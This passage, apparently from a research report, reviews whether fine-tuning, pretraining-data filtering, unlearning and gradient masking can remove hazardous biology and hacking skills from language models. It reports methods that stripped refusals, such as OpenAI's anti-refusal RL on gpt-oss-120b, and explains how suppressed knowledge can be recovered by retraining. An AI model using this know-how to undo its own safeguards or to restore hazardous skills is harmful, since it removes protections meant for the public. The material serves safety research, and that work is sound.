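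The closest thing to a biology test that Cheng, Huang and colleagues included is HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions. Mathematics training barely changed the scores, moving Qwen from 36.1% to 37.0% and Gemma from 39.2% to 38.7%. This fits the view that models get their medical and biological knowledge from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about virology problems that require reasoning from a failed experiment to its cause, where longer and more careful reasoning could help a model use what it knows.

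Cheng, Huang and colleagues also ran two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. After mathematics training, Qwen's scores fell from 74.0% to 66.3% on one and from 29.4% to 21.0% on the other, and Gemma's fell by 1 to 2 points on each. None of the practice problems concerned safety, but 200 steps of being rewarded only for answering may make a model less inclined to refuse. A company that trains a research model this way would have to repeat its refusal training afterwards, even if the model had learned nothing new about hacking or pathogens.

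## What narrow fine-tuning adds and what it removes

Mathematics practice weakened a Qwen model's refusals, and training can also weaken abilities by accident. A model trained on new material can lose much of what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in neural networks in 1989. The experiments give little reason to count on a model forgetting how to write exploits or grow viruses when it is trained hard on AI research. Such forgetting would give safety researchers the uneven model they want without extra work.

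### How training on one subject damages another

A language model uses the same billions of numbers, its weights, to answer questions about Python and about pathogens. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the current examples more likely, and nothing in that objective preserves skills the examples don't use. When the training text is varied, other examples soon restore a skill that weakens, but narrow training has no such examples.

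The distance the weights move is a poor guide to the damage, though. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied this in a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at clothing. Three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The best predictor, at 96%, was how far the network's answers on the *new* task had drifted from its original answers. They measured the drift with the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs:

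drift = sum over all answers of *P*(old) × ln(*P*(old) ÷ *P*(new))

Here *P*(old) is the probability that the original network gave an answer and *P*(new) is the probability after training.

Two networks can do the new task equally well but differ greatly in drift. The digit task accepts any even digit as the answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%, so it is right 80% of the time. Training could bring it to 99% by raising every even digit to 19.8% and lowering every odd one to 0.2%, which gives a drift of 0.43. It could also reach 99% by making the network answer "0" 98.6% of the time and give the other even digits 0.1% each. The drift is then 3.56, because the network has also learned a preference for "0" that the task doesn't require.

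A model can also carry habits from narrow training into other tasks. After enough training on code, it may answer a history question as if it were a programming exercise. The misplaced coding layout that Li, Pan and colleagues saw was a mild example. Such answers lower the model's benchmark score even if it still knows the history.

### Erased or suppressed

A lower score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the ability is gone from the weights, or that the model still has it but rarely uses it when asked in the usual way. The difference matters for dangerous skills because an attacker with a copy of the model can work hard to restore a skill.

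Prompting is the easiest check. A tester can show the model a few solved questions before the real one, or describe the kind of answer required. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the score recovers, the improvement must come from something already in them, as long as the solved questions don't give the answers away.

A stronger check is to retrain the model briefly and test it on facts that the retraining left out. Suppose a model scores 60% on virology questions and 30% after narrow training on code. The tester fine-tunes it on 100 virology questions, then tests it on questions about other virology facts. A score of 57% would mean that the model still had most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost, since the 100 questions didn't contain the facts being tested. A score of 33% would suggest that most of the loss was real. The tester also needs to give the same retraining to a model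 that never learned much virology, to measure how many points come from getting used to the question format. Failure to recover is weaker evidence than recovery, because the tester may have retrained the model too little.

Refusals are an extreme example of suppression. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on long written questions about biological risk. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that included rewards for answering, it scored above a human expert baseline of about 20%.

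It is seldom clear how much a model has forgotten after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores may reflect both lost ability and trouble with formatting, so they also compared how models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement as in the original model, a model trained by RL scored 0.94 and one trained to imitate example answers scored 0.56. Imitation had therefore changed much more than answer formatting. But a model could rearrange its internal representations and still keep the facts, so these scores don't show how much it had permanently lost.

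### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Much of the earlier work looked for ways to train a model while changing less of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = old weights + scaling factor × *A* × *B*

For a *d* × *k* block of weights, *A* is *d* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *k*, where *r* is the rank. In a 4,096 × 4,096 block, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, less than 1% as many. At rank 256, LoRA trains 12.5% as many.

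In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one set of runs, they trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. They measured learning with short programming problems (HumanEval) or school mathematics (GSM8K), and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

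The paper's tables give enough data to calculate transfer ratios. The figures below are in percentage points and cover 0.25 billion to 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Method | Change in target skill | Change in general tests | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Full fine-tuning | +11.1 | −8.0 | −0.72 |
| Python code | LoRA, rank 256 | +8.0 | −2.7 | −0.34 |
| Mathematics pages | Full fine-tuning | +13.8 | −1.6 | −0.12 |
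| Mathematics pages | LoRA, rank 256 | +4.0 | −2.2 | −0.55 |

With full fine-tuning on code, HumanEval rose from 15.2% to 26.3% and the general average fell from 62.5% to 54.5%. That is a ratio of −0.72, or about seven points of general ability lost for every ten gained in programming. LoRA halved that ratio on code. On mathematics, LoRA had the worse ratio, because it learned little and forgot slightly more. These ratios were not checked against a control run, and they leave out any changes in the first 0.25 billion tokens.

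The gap between the methods was much larger when Biderman and colleagues trained on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. LoRA at rank 256 reached 49.8% on HumanEval after four passes through the data, and full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. At those points, the LoRA model still averaged 63.1% on the general tests, while the fully fine-tuned model averaged 44.6%. Since the two were equally good at coding, the extra loss from full fine-tuning was not necessary to gain the coding skill.

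LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning partly because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Google's BERT on several language tasks in turn and repeated the experiment five times. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. Across all the tasks, however, full fine-tuning had the higher average accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%. LoRA also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old skills. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in the original domain under plain LoRA, and reduces it by penalising changes to the weights that matter most there. A larger penalty preserves more of the old skill but slows the learning of the new one.

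### Imitation and reinforcement learning

More recently, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the training method matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one of three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions, or calling software tools. Some copies learned by SFT and others by RL, using the same questions. For mathematics, the SFT examples came from DeepSeek R1, which wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one that reached the right answer. The RL copies received a reward of 1 or 0 for each of their own answers.

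Forgetting depends heavily on training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of copies with different settings and kept the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost flat with RL but fell substantially with SFT. The contrast was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep loss on the other benchmarks.

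Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to whose answers the model learns from. RL trains the model on its own answers, which resembles raising every even digit a little in the digit example. An SFT example may use wording and methods the model would hardly ever have produced, so imitating it moves the model further from where it started.

Further experiments support this account. A model fine-tuned only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as one trained with RL. A model trained by SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched the RL model's trade-off. The digit network forgot less after SFT on answers chosen to minimise drift than after RL. So SFT does not inherently cause more forgetting than RL. Drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, compared with 96% in the digit network, and the researchers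 don't know whether the relationship holds at the scale of frontier models.

This finding is evidence against the hope that research training will remove dangerous skills. Developers rely on RL for much of a modern model's skill at coding and long tasks, and in these experiments RL removed less than the other methods did.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the steps that changed the answers most tended to point more in the direction that would worsen clothing recognition. Differences in learning rate can also make methods harder to compare. Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw broader forgetting in their SFT runs than in their RL runs, but they used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT.

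Longer fine-tuning usually lowers general ability more. The table shows Llama 2's average general score, in per cent, in Biderman and colleagues' training runs on programming questions and answers.

| Passes through the data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| 2 | 57.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 55.2 | 64.6 |
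| 16 | 41.4 | 51.7 | 60.9 |

Two of the three general tests normally have four options per question and the third has two, so guessing would average about 33%. After sixteen passes, the fully fine-tuned model's average had fallen much of the way to that level. Its coding score had peaked at eight passes, so the later passes brought no benefit.

Forgetting also depends on how similar the new material is to the old. In these experiments, code caused more forgetting than mathematics, and the mathematics web pages caused the least. Biderman and colleagues point out that those pages are largely ordinary English sentences, so training on them also develops much of what the general tests require.

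Evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less when fine-tuned. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that they do, including a 2023 study of large language models by Luo and colleagues. In their own SFT runs on chemistry questions, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters started from different levels of general ability, but none became accurate on chemistry without losing a good deal of that ability. These sizes still cover a narrow range compared with frontier models.

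The simplest way to limit forgetting is to mix in general data. Biderman and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on about 326,000 examples, including conversations, reasoning, science and code. Its mathematics and conversation scores improved and its forgetting was mild, although full fine-tuning began to degrade the model after the second pass through the data. Commercial developers have good reason to mix in general data, as the Qwen team did with its 2024 coding model.

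### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Developers can also use fine-tuning to add dangerous skills deliberately. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. The model had already undergone extensive RL on a broad range of tasks, so the experiment measures what targeted training adds to strong general training.

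Wallace and colleagues first used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer a collection of specialist questions. The model improved substantially on many biology tests, but they attribute most of the improvement to the end of refusals and to web browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the others.

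For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional-level ones it had not practised. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained version 3 points below o3. Neither o3 nor any version of the model solved any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and let it choose the best of several next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points.

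They attribute the contrast to what was limiting the model. It had never refused the hacking tests, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to unlock. Looking things up on the web helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Better general agents would fix these failures, which remained after training on 264 hacking exercises.

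The model solved more challenges when it had repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many tries may be practical for somebody privately searching open-source software for flaws, but they would attract attention on a live network.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of capability. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, because the results helped it decide to release the model. But it invited outside review from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that better tools might have brought out more capability.

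Stronger models may gain more hacking skill from this kind of training, because they succeed more often and so give RL more to reinforce. The small gain is therefore compatible with the suspicion that such practice explains much of Claude Mythos Preview's skill. Still, in 2025 a well-resourced team added only a little hacking skill to a capable general model in one round of extra training.

### Why forgetting is not a safeguard

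Developers cannot choose what a model forgets by accident during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on code reduced its common sense and its knowledge of school science, and an automated researcher needs both. Hacking is closer to programming than either of these, so training on code should preserve much of a model's hacking skill. Virology is further from programming and might fade sooner, but this is a guess, because none of these studies measured weapons-related knowledge before and after narrow training.

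The developer could try to control which skills the model loses by protecting general skills and leaving virology unprotected. But an unprotected skill may still survive, particularly after RL. If its test score does fall, the developer has to check whether the knowledge is gone by trying to recover it with prompts and short retraining, as someone who had stolen the model would. Deliberate unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge, needs the same check.

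Forgetting might still help slightly with a model that stays on the company's own servers, where outsiders can't retrain it and a suppressed skill is harder to reach. But the company would have to keep the skill suppressed through every later round of training, any of which may include some biology or security material. A few such examples could be enough to bring the skill back.

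## Experiments that change the training data or erase knowledge afterwards

Accidental forgetting is too erratic to rely on, but developers can remove a skill deliberately. They can keep the relevant text out of pretraining, try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, or confine it during training to weights that they later delete. These experiments usually compare models that differ in little else, so they are the most direct tests of whether a dangerous skill can be absent while related skills remain. Researchers have removed much of the specialised biology knowledge from small models with little loss of general knowledge, but there is far less evidence on hacking.

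### Building a filter

A data filter needs examples of the unwanted text, a classifier that scores new text by how closely it resembles them, and a threshold. The developer deletes whatever scores above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted text (higher recall) but also deletes more harmless text (lower precision).

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter that could run on more than 400 million documents. It targeted the kind of biology that WMDP tests, which is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects, and the final list had 6,178 terms. The first stage of the filter uses only a text search to flag any document that contains at least two of the terms. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents processes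 the flagged documents and unflags those it classifies as harmless. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

On a test mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Used alone, it deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier with a high threshold cut that to 0.94%, so most of what the list alone deletes is probably harmless.

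A more accurate classifier does not always make a better filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's pretraining data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their labelled examples, but it cost too much to run on all the data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. When they added Sonnet as a second check on the text the small model flagged, the filter stopped working, and the trained model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that their labelled examples, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

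### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mixture richer in scientific text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. A strict filter used the keyword list throughout, and a milder one added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
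|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |

The two biology tests are cleaned-up versions of WMDP, whose original questions can often be guessed from the answer options. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. The first test removes those 405 questions. The second hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability.

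Because guessing scores 25% on both, the useful measure is how much of the model's advantage over guessing the filter removed:

share removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) ÷ (unfiltered score − 25)

On multiple-choice questions, the strict filter removed 42% of the advantage and the milder one removed 50%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the options were hidden, the strict filter removed all of the advantage and the milder one removed 84%.

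The strict filter lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.7 points. MMLU includes virology among its 57 subjects, so part of that drop may be intended. The milder filter barely lowered the score. The model trained with it also did 7 points better at predicting the last word of a passage. Knowing less virology is unlikely to explain that gain, which suggests that gaps of a few points between these models may reflect chance or the text that replaced the deleted documents.

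These models were weak, though. The unfiltered one scored 45% on MMLU, about half of what Qwen3-Coder-Next scores, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it could answer half of the WMDP questions. The experiment separates hazardous biology from general knowledge, but it does not show whether the same filter would preserve the abilities of a model good enough to do research.

Anthropic's results point the same way but are weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing,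 so there was little hazardous knowledge to remove. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

Among released models, gpt-oss-120b comes closest to what safety researchers want, a model that is good at science and coding but lacks hazardous knowledge. OpenAI trained it on text that emphasised science and coding, after filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It solves 62.4% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and answers 80.1% of the graduate science questions in GPQA, so this kind of filtering is compatible with strong performance in both areas. The filter's effect is harder to judge because OpenAI released no unfiltered version for comparison. Any ignorance it produced disappeared when Wallace and colleagues trained the model further, in training that included web search.

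### Filtering single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) labels individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article on hydroponic farming contains one clause about *E. coli*, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while token labels let a model learn from the rest and skip the clause. Rathi and Radford either let the model read the flagged tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

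Rathi and Radford used models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to have real dangerous skills. They therefore removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology, the closest field. When flagged tokens were replaced, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

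Those ratios can be converted to model sizes, because compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters under the training recipe they used. On medical text, the token-filtered model was about as good as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters (1.8 billion ÷ √7,000), and the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million. Since 22 million is well below the smallest size in their main experiments, the 7,000 probably comes from extrapolating a trend line and is best read as "very large".

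Other tests support the result without that assumption. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. When they answered health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in other sciences and the humanities did not change, but biology scores dropped slightly with token filtering. As in Anthropic's experiment, filtering out one subject seems to slightly reduce knowledge of a closely related one.

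Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which matters because frontier models are far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their classifier mislabelled about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filter noticeably worse. A developer can compensate by deleting much more text and training a larger model on the rest, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

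Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens replaced refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. They think this is because the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easy. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

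### What a filtered model can still do

O'Brien and colleagues wrote a second test with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did poorly from memory but well when the abstract was in the prompt, so the filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and use them. This helps a developer who wants a capable research assistant, but it makes the filter less protective if the model has a web browser, though a person with the same browser could look up much of the material anyway.

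The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the target biology, over ten times more than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, and that a better attack might do more. According to *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to make models harder to retrain, stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. Good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

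Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers had improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it further on the excluded genomes, but that nobody knew how well it would have done without the filter. The study therefore trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering.

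### Adding code and measuring other skills

Researchers have also run the opposite experiment, increasing one kind of text in the training data and testing whether other skills improve. In controlled runs, Petty and colleagues found that more code improved performance on structured tasks and arithmetic but reduced general knowledge. Other studies also found mixed effects. These results matter because, if code improved every skill, a developer who trained a model heavily for AI research would also raise all its dangerous capabilities.

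An early comparison had more positive results. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with one of the same size trained only on text. The model trained on both did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming, although it had also trained on more tokens in total.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from many existing models and adds some small training runs. It estimates that models reason best in ordinary language when code makes up 15% to 25% of their training data. Earlier research had suggested 25%. Beyond that range, further code seems to displace more useful text.

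*The Magic Correlations* (2026) tests code shares of 25%, 35% and 45% in nine data mixtures, so its lowest share is already at the top of the useful range. In models with one billion parameters, more code was associated with much lower scores on two tests of how the physical world behaves, with correlations of −0.94 for HellaSwag and −0.77 for PIQA. The correlations with tests of social reasoning, common sense and yes-or-no questions were positive, between 0.24 and 0.51. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual test of significance, so only the losses pass and the gains could be chance. The proposed explanation for the losses is that code contains few descriptions of physical events.

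Researchers hypothesize that code helps reasoning because its logic is consistent, it is unambiguous, and programs build large structures from small ones, but these explanations are unconfirmed. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tries to separate these properties by fine-tuning models on matched datasets, whose answers to the same kinds of instruction are written in either ordinary language or one of ten programming languages.

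None of these studies measured hacking or hazardous biology. The losses on general knowledge make it unlikely that extra code teaches a model much virology, at least in pretraining. Hacking is different because, like software work, it depends on code. A developer who cut the share of code in the training data to limit hacking would damage research skill first.

### Erasing knowledge after training

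Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from an existing model, which takes far less compute than filtering the training data and pretraining again. The 2024 WMDP paper introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies still use as a standard comparison.

RMU works on a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token. It needs a set of texts to forget, such as papers on hazardous biology, and a set to retain. Fine-tuning then minimises

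loss = ‖*h*(forget) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* · ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the activity of the model under training, *h*₀ is the activity of the original model, and *u* is a random direction chosen once at the start. The number *c* sets how far training pushes the activity along *u*, and *α* sets the weight on texts whose knowledge the model should keep. The first term drives the activity for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive much the same signal whatever the text contains and cannot work out an answer from it. The second term penalises any departure from *h*₀ on the texts whose knowledge should be kept.

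WMDP can test unlearning because a successful method should lower scores on the hazardous questions towards 25% while leaving scores on general tests such as MMLU unchanged. The biology part comes with 24,453 papers to forget and 66,360 general biology papers to retain, and the cybersecurity part has a corresponding set to forget. The papers to forget include those the questions came from, so a low score after unlearning shows that the method worked on its target material but is weaker evidence that it removed hazardous knowledge from other sources.

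The damage to neighbouring subjects depends heavily on the retained texts, because the second term protects only what resembles them. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which pushes the model's internal activity on harmful texts away from its original direction. It affected general test scores about as little as filtering did. However, the models also failed questions on hazardous biology when given a passage containing the answer. That helps prevent misuse, but it would make such a model less useful for reading the literature to scientists whose work is close to hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use another unlearning method, which in earlier tests had made models write less fluently and perform worse on unrelated tasks.

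Later work has generally found that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it, and that modest further training brings much of it back.

### Confining a skill to chosen weights

Filtering discards every flagged text, so the model learns nothing from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that instead lets the developer choose which weights can learn from which text. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies a small change to every weight in the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the example's subject. If only one small set of weights can learn from virology texts, the developer can later set those weights to zero.

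Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways:

| Text | How the model trains on it |
|---|---|
| Clearly about the target subject | Changes only the reserved weights |
| Clearly harmless | Trains with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them |
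| Uncertain | Changes all the weights as usual |

They first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In a model with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block for Spanish. The advantage over filtering appeared when they left some Spanish stories unlabelled. A filtered model learned Spanish quickly from even a few missed stories. In the masked model, the missed stories mostly changed the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already handled Spanish, so deleting the reserved weights still removed most of the language. The masked model's English was somewhat worse than a filtered model's.

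A second experiment bears more directly on neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using masking to try to remove biology, and compared it with models trained on filtered data. One filter deleted only the biology articles, and a stricter one also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of ability on other topics, including those closest to biology, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Restoring the biology knowledge took about as much further training as it did after the strict filter, and seven times as much as after RMU. All of these models are tiny, but in the story experiments less of the target subject leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

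Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add separate modules to a network and train each to specialise in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or specialised code. Removing a module approximates a model trained with that subject filtered out of the data. One training run can serve different users with different combinations of modules, and the amount of training does not rise with the number of combinations. For five combinations, it was a fifth of the amount needed to train separate filtered models. A company could give its automated safety researchers a model without the virology module and give a vaccine laboratory the complete one. However, anyone who stole the complete model would get every module, so the modules would need separate protection.

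### Specific knowledge and general skill

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filters worked on their biology questions when other groups had mixed results with toxic language. They suggest that scientific facts are precise and a model can learn them only from a small part of its training text, while rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests needs no particular fact and can emerge from almost any text. The hypothesis concerns behaviour more than ability, but the same reasoning suggests that a filter should work better on skills that depend on rare facts than on skills a model can assemble from common material.

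Much of the danger in biology comes from factual knowledge. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique has no obvious way to deduce it from knowing how to program. The experiments support this fairly well. Filtering removed a large share of the above-chance score on hazardous biology and medicine, the losses in neighbouring biology were small, and the open-book test showed that the models could still read and reason. Virology also requires reasoning, though, and a filter would do less to limit the kind that let GPT-5.5 plan a sensible follow-up study, especially in a model that can look up the facts it lacks.

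Hacking should be harder to filter. A developer could delete descriptions of attacks, collections of working exploits and guides to evading detection, but not the debugging skill that attacks share with AI research. Evasion and knowledge of attack techniques look easier to withhold, since both have changed separately from coding skill in some models. Exploit development falls between these and debugging in difficulty.

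The experiments have hardly tested this second half. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's collection of texts on hacking as examples of harmless documents when training their classifier, so their filtered models kept that material by design. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and Shilov and colleagues removed biology. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity, so their work comes closest to comparing the two fields. But removing what a model learned from texts about security is easier than removing its ability to attack a program, and testing that ability requires a model strong enough to complete an attack.

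A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one without any text on attacks, give both the same practice at software engineering and machine-learning research, and compare them on exploit development. The practice matters because software gives immediate feedback. A model that knows nothing about a certain kind of exploit can still run the program, see it crash and try something else thousands of times, so ordinary coding practice might restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed. A model can't recover a missing fact about growing viruses this way, because it has no laboratory.
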